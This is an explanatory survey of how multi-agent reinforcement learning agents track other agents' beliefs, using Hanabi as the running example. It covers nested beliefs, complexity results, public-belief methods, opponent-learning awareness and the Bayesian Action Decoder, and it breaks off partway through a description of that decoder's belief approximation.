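# Tracking other agents' beliefs in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether it works with more than two players

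## What it means for a learning agent to track another agent's beliefs

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error, from rewards, how to act in a shared environment. Each agent usually sees only part of that environment, and much of what it needs to know depends on what the others have seen, what they believe and what they are about to do. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to use that representation to make predictions or choose actions. Some researchers build this ability into learning agents, and they often test it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark because it makes reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions central. They added that methods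 inspired by theory of mind had yet to scale past two players.

### One turn of Hanabi

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5, which makes 25 types of card. Together the players build one stack per colour, from the 1 up to the 5, and each card on a stack earns a point, for a top score of 25. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in games with four or five.

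On their turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint identifies every card of a given colour or rank in one teammate's hand, and uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or finishing a stack returns a token, up to the limit of eight. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. When the team loses its third life, the game ends and the score drops to zero, though many researchers have instead counted the cards played up to that point. Otherwise play continues until all five stacks are complete, or until everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out.

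The players may not talk, and hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, while it wants to place 25 cards and a player needs to know both colour and rank to be certain of any one of them. Players therefore infer more from a hint than it literally states. In one of the paper's examples, four people are playing and the red stack is empty. One player points to a single card in a neighbour's hand and says it is red. The neighbour doesn't know its rank, but there would have been little reason to use a hint on a red card of no immediate use, especially when someone else holds a blue 1 that was worth a hint. The neighbour concludes that the card is playable, which makes it the red 1. Because naming the rank would have been more natural, they may even suspect that they hold another 1 that can't be played.

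The colour of the card is what researchers call grounded information, because it would be true even if the partner chose hints at random. The agent infers the rest by asking why the partner chose that hint over the others. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) treats these as two separate levels of meaning. The Hanabi software that Bard and colleagues released for experiments records the grounded information for the agent by default. An agent that uses this record doesn't need to remember past hints, but it must still learn what its partners' choices imply.

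### The team as a formal model

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein and colleagues set out in the early 2000s in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. A Dec-POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probability of each next state given what all the agents do, a rule that determines what each agent observes, and one reward that the whole team shares. In Hanabi, the state includes every hand and the order of the deck, but players cannot see the deck order or their own cards.

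Agent *i*'s action-observation history at time *t*, written (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), is everything it has seen and done so far. A policy assigns a probability to each action for each possible history, and a joint policy contains one such policy per agent. Because a policy depends only on the history, an agent must use the same action probabilities in two different deals that give it the same history. The team tries to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

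A belief is a probability distribution over something the agent cannot see, given its history. When an agent is alone in its environment, a belief about the state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. Other agents, however, act on what they have seen and concluded, so a belief about only the state, such as the cards in a card game, can leave out facts that matter for predicting what happens next.

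### Updating a belief on a teammate's action

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put Bayesian reasoning at the centre of theory of mind and write out the update that an ideal player would make on seeing a teammate act. In simplified notation it is

P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s*) · π(*a* | *h*(*s*)) / Σ P(*s*′) · π(*a* | *h*(*s*′))

Here *s* is a possible hidden situation, P(*s*) is the player's belief in it before the action, *a* is the teammate's action, π is the teammate's policy, and *h*(*s*) is the history the teammate would have if *s* were true. The sum runs over all situations *s*′ that the player still considers possible. The new belief in a situation is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that the teammate would act this way in that situation.

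Suppose a player has just learned from a teammate's hint that one of their cards is red, and sees no other red card anywhere. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so on grounded information alone the card is a red 1, and playable, with probability 0.3. To update that probability, the player estimates how likely the teammate was to give this hint if the card is a red 1, and how likely if it is any other red card. Both estimates depend on the kind of teammate. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

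| Assumed habit of the teammate | Chance of this hint if the card is a red 1 | Chance if it is another red card | Belief that the card is a red 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the colour of cards that are ready to play | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Chooses hints at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Names the colour of cards that are safe to discard | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the red 1 gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the other cards get 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability that the card is the red 1 is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. The card, the hint and the starting belief are the same in every row, so the sensible move changes only because the player's model of the teammate changes. A player who assumes the top row's habit when the teammate has the bottom row's will play the card with some confidence and lose a life about nine times in ten.

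A belief is undefined until one specifies which policy produced the history. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method on this point. A teammate that acts at random is a useful special case, because its choice of action provides no evidence and the belief then depends only on grounded information. With several teammates, the player needs a model of each one's policy and has to update its belief after every action that any of them takes.

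### What there is to track

The formula contains more than one unknown, and methods differ in which ones they estimate. The most basic unknown is the hidden state, which in Hanabi is mainly the player's own cards.

Another agent's beliefs enter through *h*(*s*), since the teammate acted on what it had seen. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) gives an example. To estimate how likely another player is to play their red 2, one has to guess both how that player makes decisions and what they currently believe about the card.

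Many methods try to infer an agent's policy, meaning how it makes decisions, or some summary of that policy, from its behaviour. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys this work and defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function from observed interaction to a prediction of some property, such as the agent's next action, its goal or a class like "aggressive". A common term in this work is an agent's type. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005), a type combines an agent's beliefs with whatever else determines its best choice, including its available actions, the quality of its senses and its preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network with three components. One condensed an agent's past episodes into a description of its lasting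 character, another condensed the current episode into a description of its current mental state, and a third predicted behaviour from both. In small grid worlds, the network's predictions took into account that an agent can be wrong about where an object is. However, the network only observed other agents and did not use what it inferred to make decisions of its own.

An agent can track another agent's intentions more directly. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network estimates the probability of each intention on a fixed list. For Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the list might include fetching an onion.

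Finally, an agent may try to track how another agent is learning. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour to keep the task simple, but agents that train together keep changing. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had each agent maximise the reward it would get after the other agent's next learning step, whereas an ordinary learner maximises its reward against the other agent as it is now. They tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two agents with the new rule arrived at tit-for-tat, each copying the other's previous move. They derived the rule for two agents and state that it extends to any number.

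### Orders of belief

A first-order belief is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is about another agent's first-order belief, a third-order belief is about a second-order one, and so on. Beliefs above the first order are called higher-order. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent A who wrongly believes that a locked door is unlocked. An agent B who understands the situation holds the first-order belief that the door is locked and the second-order belief that A thinks it is unlocked. A second-order belief can therefore be correct even when the belief it describes is false.

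Experienced Hanabi players exploit such mistakes. In the finesse, a move Bard and colleagues describe (names added here), Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2. The white stack needs a 2 next, so Carl will assume his card is the white 2 and play it. Bob, whose turn comes before Carl's, can see that the card is really the red 2 and that the red stack is still empty. He has to work out what Carl will believe, see that it is false, and ask why Ann would invite the error. The only sensible explanation is that Bob himself holds the red 1 and is supposed to play it first. He does, which makes Carl's red 2 playable, and the players place two cards for one hint token. The finesse needs three players, one to give the hint, one to misread it, and one to anticipate the misreading.

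Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow beliefs of this kind to nest to any depth, but in general only approximate solutions can be computed. The number of nested beliefs also grows with each added player. One way to avoid the recursion is to track a public belief, which is what an onlooker would believe if they saw only what all the players see.

### Building the tracking into a learner

Nothing in a Dec-POMDP obliges an agent to calculate any of this. A policy only has to turn histories into good actions, and a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, can learn to do so from reward alone. Hu and Foerster count on such networks to develop an implicit stand-in for the belief, while expecting it to fall short of the exact one. A designer can still steer what the network learns. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that the designer builds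 into a learner's structure, loss or training data, and theory of mind can enter this way at four places:

- The designer computes a belief and gives it to the policy as an input. The Bayesian Action Decoder of Foerster and colleagues works like this, with a public belief over the players' cards.
- The designer adds an auxiliary prediction loss, a second training signal that penalises the network for wrong guesses about hidden facts. Hu and Foerster tested one in Hanabi.
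- The designer adds an extra reward. Oguntola and colleagues pay each agent more the better it predicts the others' beliefs. They combine this with a prediction loss for first-order beliefs.
- The designer changes how the training data come about. In off-belief learning, the method of Hu and colleagues, an agent learns to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy, such as random play, had produced them, while it expects sensible play from then on.

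A prediction loss changes what the network represents, while an extra reward based on the same error also changes which situations the agent seeks out. Oguntola and colleagues hoped the reward would lead agents toward situations in which the others' beliefs are easy to predict, for instance by watching or communicating more.

Hu and Foerster also altered the training data, because agents in training sometimes act at random to explore, which makes their actions harder to interpret. Suppose a teammate's rule is to give the red hint exactly when the card is playable. The hint then raises the belief in the example above from 0.3 to 1. If the teammate follows the rule only half the time and otherwise picks at random among twenty actions, the hint raises the belief only to 0.9. If it always picks at random, the belief stays at 0.3. During training, their Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) therefore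 shows teammates both the action an agent took and the one it would have taken without exploring. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same.

Such shortcuts are possible because all the agents usually train under common control, so they can share information freely. After training, each agent must act on its own history.

### Self-play, cross-play and private conventions

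That common control also makes scores hard to interpret. In self-play, a policy is trained or tested with copies of itself, and most published Hanabi scores come from self-play tests. In cross-play, policies from separate training runs play together. Inter-seed cross-play is the case where those runs use the same algorithm and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events of training. The wider goal is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well at the first meeting with a partner not seen in training.

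The two kinds of test can give different results because of conventions, which are agreed meanings for actions that the rules do not fix, such as "red means play this" or "red means throw this away". Either convention can work well if the whole team follows it, and self-play gives agents no reason to prefer the one a stranger would use. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on a lever worth 1, but which one varies from run to run, so agents from separate runs fail to match. Strangers can single out only the 0.9 lever, but a learner that maximises its self-play score will never choose it.

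Agents with incompatible conventions can also do worse than agents with none. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three actions in which a pair scores 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. The two best self-play solutions each score 2, but an agent from one paired with an agent from the other scores −2, although choosing the third action would have guaranteed 1.

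Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents to play two-player Hanabi, using four network designs with three seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took it as an instruction to play the second. Hu and colleagues then trained agents with partners for whom the colours had been randomly relabelled, so that no colour could acquire a private meaning. The self-play average was almost unchanged at 23.93, while the cross-play average rose to 15.32. This suggests that conventions were the main cause of the low cross-play scores, though differences in network design may explain part of the drop. Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with the best agent trained by this method and one with a strong self-play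 agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the agent trained on relabelled colours and 9.15 with the self-play agent. If a team lost its third life, its score was the number of cards played before that.

With more than two players, cross-play also requires deciding who fills the other seats. Forkel and colleagues define it for *n* players by drawing each player from a different joint policy and averaging over the ways to seat them. Bard and colleagues recommend testing an agent with copies of a single other agent in all the remaining seats, so that the other players' failures to coordinate with one another do not count against it. The tested agent then meets only one unfamiliar set of conventions, however large the team. Even so, when Bard and colleagues tried this with four players, the scores of agents that had done fairly well with copies of themselves collapsed, much as they had with two.

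## What theory says about the cost of tracking more agents

Extra players could make belief tracking harder because the team's planning problem gets harder, because there are more beliefs about beliefs to track, or because each player knows less. Theorists have studied all three possibilities, mostly without considering neural networks, and their answers differ.

### Worst-case complexity

Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. For a Dec-POMDP, the usual problem is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, starting at two. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed answers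 a computer can check in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and theorists expect the worst cases to take longer than exponential time.

The problem is easier for a single agent with partial information. It is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding a second agent moves the problem into a harder complexity class, but adding a third does not move it into a harder one still.

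The proof uses two agents who must tile a huge grid. The environment shows each agent one position, and each names a tile for it without knowing which position the other saw. If the positions are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can avoid every penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, which can be exponentially larger than the problem's written description. The problem is hard because each agent must choose a tile that works for every position the other might have seen, and this happens even with only two agents.

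For a while, one hardness result seemed to depend on a third player. It concerned teams whose combined observations always reveal the full state. The original conference version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proved these problems NEXP-complete for three or more agents, by adding to a two-agent problem a third agent who sees everything but can do nothing. The two-agent case stayed open until the journal version, which proved it just as hard.

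A problem can grow a great deal while staying in the same complexity class. Suppose each agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and acts for three steps. It can encounter seven observation sequences, counting the empty one, and a deterministic policy picks an action for each, so it has 2⁷ = 128 such policies. Two agents have 16,384 joint policies, three have about 2 million and five have about 34 billion. Longer games add more than larger teams do, since two agents who act for five steps have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The description of the problem also grows with the number of agents, because it lists an outcome for every combination of actions. With ten actions each, two agents have 100 combinations and five have 100,000.

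Many practical problems are also easier than the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of team problems ranging in difficulty from NEXP to P, and gave algorithms that solve two useful classes exactly in polynomial time.

### What grows with each added player

Counting what a player would have to keep track of shows the effect of team size more directly. Beliefs about beliefs form chains, such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carl believes". If no one appears twice in a row, *n* players can form *n*(*n* − 1)^(*k* − 1) chains that are *k* minds long. Two players can form only two chains of any given length, because each chain has to alternate between them. Five players can form 5 chains of one mind, 20 of two minds and 80 of three.

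The count is different when a player does not know how its teammates make decisions. If each teammate could be any of *m* types, the player has *m*^(*n* − 1) joint hypotheses about them. The table uses ten types and adds the card counts for Hanabi.

| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of two minds | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Chains of three minds | 2 | 12 | 36 | 80 |
| Joint hypotheses, ten types per teammate | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
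| Cards in a player's own unseen hand | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Teammates' cards that a player sees | 5 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Cards that a public belief must cover | 10 | 15 | 16 | 20 |

In Hanabi, a player's uncertainty about the cards shrinks as the team grows, because a player in a five-player game holds four unseen cards instead of the five held in a two-player game, and sees more of the deck. With 25 types of card, and counting the order of the cards, there are at most 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possible five-card hands and about 391,000 possible four-card hands. An onlooker who sees only what everyone sees becomes more uncertain with every added player. The upper limit on possible deals of the hands rises from about 10¹⁴ with two players to about 10²⁸ with five.

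Beliefs about beliefs connect the two card counts. If Ann guesses her own hand, she knows everything Bob has seen, because she already sees every other hand that he sees. She is therefore no more uncertain about his observations than about her own cards. But to work out what Bob believes, she has to consider other hands he might think he holds, and to work out what Bob thinks Carl believes, she has to consider other hands for Carl too. A chain that passes through every player involves every hand, which is the same 10 to 20 cards that the public belief covers. In a two-player game, a chain involves at most two hands.

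The number of hypotheses about types depends on the test. In self-play, all players use the same policy, so there is only one type and nothing to infer. In the test that Bard and colleagues recommend, a player joins a group that it knows to be copies of a single stranger, so ten types give ten hypotheses for any team size. With four teammates, the count reaches 10,000 only if their types may all differ.

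With four teammates who could each be any of ten types, a player has 10,000 joint hypotheses to track. If evidence about one teammate had no bearing on the others, the player could instead keep ten probabilities for each teammate, or 40 numbers in all. In Hanabi, evidence about one teammate does affect beliefs about the others, because the same guess about the player's own hand has to explain what all the teammates did. If only the number of teammates of each type matters, and not which ones they are, the 10,000 hypotheses reduce to 715. Some methods for larger groups use this kind of interchangeability.

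### Nested models of the others

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP defines how an agent should act when it has beliefs about other agents' beliefs. It describes the problem from one agent's point of view, and that agent need not share a reward with the others. The agent's belief covers pairs of a physical state and a model of the other agent. With more agents, each pair becomes a combination of a state and one model per other agent, which is where the *m*^(*n* − 1) count comes from.

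Some of the framework's models of another agent are simple, such as one in which that agent picks its actions at random. Others treat it as rational, with its own beliefs and preferences. After each step, the modeling agent predicts what the other agent did, what it then observed, and how it would have updated its beliefs.

Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen for growls, which it traces to the right door 85% of the time. In the two-agent version, whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each agent can also hear doors creak, though not perfectly. An agent that treats the other as noise has to discount all its past evidence by some fixed amount. An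 agent that models the other can estimate when the other was ready to open a door, and so when its own evidence went out of date. In general, policies that use such models do at least as well as comparable policies without them, and usually better.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the calculation finite by cutting off the nesting at a chosen depth. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. Such an agent may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. If the agent considers *M* models at each level, *l* levels require solving on the order of *M*ˡ single-agent problems. When each of the *n* − 1 others needs its own *M* models, this becomes ((*n* − 1)*M*)ˡ. For ten models and two levels, that is about 100 problems with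 one other agent and 1,600 with four others.

Approximation removes only part of this difficulty. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the beliefs at each level by random samples. This makes beliefs easier to store and update, but it doesn't ease the search through possible policies. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that the belief space is very large, that the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the game, and that nesting makes both problems worse.

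Different chains can also share their results. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds on a model from economics in which level-0 agents act at random or by a simple rule. In the simpler of its two versions, an agent at each higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it and plays the best response. Every chain that reaches Carl at a given level therefore gives him the same policy, so five agents with three levels need at most 15 policies, although they can form 80 chains of three minds. The drawback is that Ann's idea of what Bob thinks of Carl can't differ from anyone else's. Finding a best response still requires averaging over every combination of actions the others may take, and the framework assumes that all agents see the full state. The paper contains no experiments.

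### Replacing nested beliefs with a public belief

Teams that plan together have an exact way to avoid the nesting. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who knows only the common information, meaning what all the agents know. Because the coordinator doesn't know what each agent has seen privately, it gives each one a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible piece of private information.

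They illustrate the idea with two agents who each see one shared bit and one private bit, and who each choose between two actions. An agent's strategy fixes an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each agent has 16 strategies and the pair has 256 joint strategies. The coordinator knows the shared bit, so for each value of that bit it compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, or 32 in total. By the same arithmetic, five agents have 1,048,576 joint strategies, and the coordinator compares 2,048 sets of prescriptions. The reduction grows with the number of agents, but the number of sets the coordinator compares still quadruples with each added agent.

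In a game with many steps, the coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial information, so its own belief about everything hidden from it is all it needs to remember. That belief is

Π = P(state, every agent's private information | common information)

and the theorem is that the team loses nothing if each agent chooses its action from Π and its own private information alone. No agent has to store a belief about another's belief. Anyone who wants to know what Bob would believe, given some private information, can calculate it from Π. The coordinator is only a device for the proof, since each agent can compute Π for itself.

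The result requires that all agents remember the common information perfectly, and that a protocol fixed in advance determine what each agent adds to it and what it keeps private. For games without an end, *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) adds the condition that private information must not grow without limit. If there is no common information, the method saves nothing.

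The agents must also agree on their strategies before they start, because Π, like any belief, depends on the policies that produced the history. Partners who meet for the first time have no agreed strategy, so each may compute a different Π from the same public events. The theorem therefore covers teams that train together and is much less useful for agents that have to coordinate with strangers.

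Hanabi suits the method in other respects, because every play, discard and hint is public. The Bayesian Action Decoder is a learned version of this approach for Hanabi. Choosing the prescriptions is difficult because, as Mahajan and Mannan explain, each planning step searches over rules rather than actions. A Hanabi prescription has to cover every set of hands the acting player might see, up to 25⁵ with two players and 25¹⁶, or about 2 × 10²², with five. The common-information approach removes the beliefs about beliefs, but the search still grows quickly with the number of players.

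How quickly the cost grows depends on how the agents' private information is related. In Mahajan and Mannan's example, two devices share a radio channel and each can store one packet of data. A prescription specifies whether a device transmits if it has a packet, so there are four possible pairs of prescriptions. Because packets arrive at the devices independently, three probabilities describe the whole public belief: one for each device having a packet and one for the channel being busy. Five such devices would need six probabilities and 32 sets of prescriptions. If the arrivals are related, this simplification fails, and Mahajan and Mannan can no longer identify a dynamic program for the infinite-horizon version of the problem. Hanabi hands come from one deck, so one player's cards affect the odds for everyone else's, and a belief that treats each card separately is an approximation.

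### What the counts imply for learned methods

A trained neural network compresses a history into a fixed number of values instead of listing chains or hypotheses one by one. Losing information can lower its score but doesn't increase its computing time. The counts show how much computation the explicit calculation takes and where an approximation has to leave something out. They don't show how much the omission lowers the score, because many of the counted beliefs may never change the best action. Measuring that effect requires experiments with the larger teams.

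Some learned methods are also subject to this growth. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to sample what other agents believe. To model another agent's belief, a network has to produce *K* samples, because a single sample can't distinguish certainty from ignorance. Suppose one player listens for a tiger while another stands further away and can hear that the tiger growled but not from which door. After a growl, the distant player should conclude that the first player now knows where the tiger is. A single sample of the first player's belief is "left" half the time, with or without a growl. Five samples are all "left" half the time after a growl, but only about 3% of the time after silence.

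For *n* players, the computation needed to nest such groups grows as (*nK*)ˡ, where level 0 is a belief about the world and *l* is the highest level. With *K* = 10 samples and *l* = 2, this rises from 400 for two players to 2,500 for five. Moreno and colleagues expect strongly diminishing returns from the higher levels, which would make it reasonable to stop at a low level. This is plausible, but their main experiment used a two-player game.

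Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, stop after one level of belief about belief. They rely on alternating training, in which one agent learns while the others stay fixed, for the effect of deeper reasoning. They write their method for any number of agents, but to choose an action, an agent must sum over all *m*^(*n* − 1) combinations of the others' private states. They also tested it only in two-player games, which can't show this growth or the growth in chains because both are at their smallest with two players.

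### Agents that track each other's learning

An agent that predicts how others will learn has different costs. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, is the method with which Foerster and colleagues obtained tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected returns, which depend on both sets of parameters. A LOLA agent assumes that the other's next learning step will be η∇₂V², the step of an ordinary learner, where ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to θ². It adjusts its own parameters to raise its return after that step:

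θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The constants δ and η are step sizes. The first added term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next learning step, and ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses as a result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second term gives an agent a reason to reward cooperation, because doing so teaches the other to cooperate.

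Carried out for *n* agents, the same derivation gives agent *i* one such correction for each other learner:

θⁱ ← θⁱ + δ ∇ᵢVⁱ + δη Σ (∇ⱼVⁱ)ᵀ ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVʲ, summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each agent therefore computes *n* − 1 corrections, so groups of two, three, four and five agents compute 2, 6, 12 and 20 in total. This total grows modestly compared with the other counts, partly because the method looks only one step ahead. Foerster and colleagues also found that, in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained nothing more by using higher-order corrections to try to exploit a LOLA agent.

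*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: the agent must know the others' learning rule, estimates of the second derivatives are noisy, and the update leaves out any effect beyond the next step. *COLA* (2022) adds that LOLA assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner, so its prediction is wrong when the other agent also uses LOLA. In a group of five LOLA agents, each would mispredict the other four.

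Later methods drop the second derivatives. One of them, Advantage Alignment, is described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*

The algorithm described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* makes an action that benefits another agent more attractive in proportion to how well the interaction has gone for the learner so far, and less attractive if it has gone badly. This adjustment is a sum of products, with one product for each other agent. The paper describes the algorithm as workable with more than two agents and with partial observation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) argues that agents can learn to cooperate without explicitly calculating how the others learn.

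In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary learners with LOLA and SHAPER in four games with three to five players, where each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. SHAPER plays 1,000 episodes in a row against learners that update after each one. It remembers the earlier episodes and adjusts its own policy only at the end, so it learns how to influence the others without computing their gradients.

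A single LOLA or SHAPER agent among ordinary learners generally raised the group's total reward, and SHAPER did better than LOLA in most of the games. The advantage over ordinary learning shrank as players were added, even though SHAPER doesn't compute a correction for each learner. With three players, SHAPER exploited the others in every game, but with more players its success varied. It had the most trouble in the two games that reward cooperation only if enough players join in. Two SHAPER agents playing these games coordinated with each other in groups of three but not in larger groups.

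Souly and colleagues suggest that larger groups are harder because an agent has to model what its co-players believe about one another. Difficulty also depends on the structure of the game. In one of the two games, groups of four and five both needed three cooperators, which made the problem easier for the larger group. Players choosing at random reach three cooperators 50% of the time in a group of five and 31% of the time in a group of four.

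## Self-play experiments with a computed belief in Hanabi

When all the players follow the same strategy and know it, a public belief can replace their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Self-play meets this condition, and researchers have used it to build Hanabi programs that calculate a belief and act on it. One program uses the belief throughout training. Others start from a trained policy and use a belief to search for better moves during play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) has since set new records with two, three, four and five players, so most of the scores below are out of date. The older experiments still show which parts of belief tracking get harder with more players.

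### How the Bayesian Action Decoder chooses a move

The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, is a learned version of the coordinator in the common-information theorem. Foerster and colleagues call this coordinator the public agent. It is a neural network whose decisions depend only on public information, and every player runs an identical copy. Each turn has four steps:

1. Every player computes the same public belief about the hidden cards.
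2. The public agent gives the player whose turn it is a prescription, here called a partial policy: a rule with a move for every set of cards they might see.
3. The player finds the entry for the cards they actually see, and makes that move.
4. Everyone knows the rule, so everyone removes from the public belief the hands for which the rule would have produced a different move.

The learning algorithm treats the public belief and the visible cards as the state, and the partial policy as the action. The next state depends on the whole partial policy as well as the move, because a hint conveys little if the player would have given it no matter what cards they saw.

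Foerster and colleagues first tried the method on a small game with two players. Each player receives a card, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and sees only their own. The first player picks A, B or C. The second player sees that move and then also picks A, B or C. Both receive the same payoff:

| First player's move | Payoff if the cards match | Payoff if the cards differ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 if the second player picks A, otherwise 0 | 10 if the second player picks C, otherwise 0 |
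| B | 8 if the second player picks B, otherwise 4 | 8 if the second player picks B, otherwise 4 |
| C | 10 if the second player picks A, otherwise 0 | 10 if the second player picks C, but always 0 if the first player holds the 2 |

Two players who always pick B earn 8 without communicating. To earn 10, the second player has to know whether the cards match, so the first player has to reveal their card through their move. The only code that works on every deal is to pick C with a 1 and A with a 2. The reverse code fails on one deal in four and averages 7.5, which is worse than always picking B. A first player who picks A with one card and B with the other also reveals their card, but the team averages only 9, because B never earns more than 8. A learner can settle on this code and miss the better one.

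Before the first move, the public belief gives each of the first player's two possible cards a probability of 0.5. A rule for the first player assigns one of three actions to each card, so there are 3² = 9 possible rules. Suppose the public agent picks the rule "C with a 1, A with a 2", and the first player holds a 2 and so plays A. The public belief that the first player holds a 2 then rises to 1. The public agent can now give the second player the rule "C with a 1, A with a 2", and the team earns 10 whichever card the second player has.

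An ordinary learner has trouble finding this code because it explores by choosing individual moves at random. Suppose that, early in training, the first player picks A 60% of the time with a 2 and 40% of the time with a 1. Seeing an A raises the second player's belief in a 2 only to 0.6, so their best reply earns 6 on average. That is less than the safe 8, so both players learn to pick B. BAD avoids this problem by randomising the choice of rule instead. The public agent tries different rules across games, but within each game all the players know which rule is in force, because they share a random seed beforehand and so draw the same rule.

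In this small game, BAD clearly beat a standard policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its probabilities toward moves that earned more. Foerster and colleagues also tried reinforcing every entry in the chosen rule instead of only the move the player made, but this added little. Hu and Foerster later found that a simple Q-learner, which keeps a table of estimated payoffs, matched BAD, averaging about 9.5.

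### From two cards to a full deck

Full-size Hanabi has too many possible hands for a program to write out a belief over all of them, or a rule with a move for every view. BAD computes the rule's entries only as needed. Its network takes the public belief and one possible view of the teammate's cards, and outputs a probability for each move. The shared seed then determines the rule's move for that view. Any player can compute the move for any view by running the network with the same seed.

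Foerster and colleagues use a factorised approximation of the belief, which stores a separate probability distribution for each card position. With two players there are ten positions and 25 types of card, so the belief takes 250 numbers. The program starts from the grounded information, setting the probability that a position holds a given type in proportion to the number of copies that have not yet appeared on the table, or to zero if a hint rules that type out.

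This starting estimate can count the same card twice. Suppose one red 4 and one red 5 remain, and hints have shown that Ann's first card is the red 5. Bob has a card that he knows only to be red. Counting copies gives Bob's card an equal chance of being the 4 or the 5, although Ann already holds the 5. The program corrects this by subtracting the copies that it expects to find in other positions:

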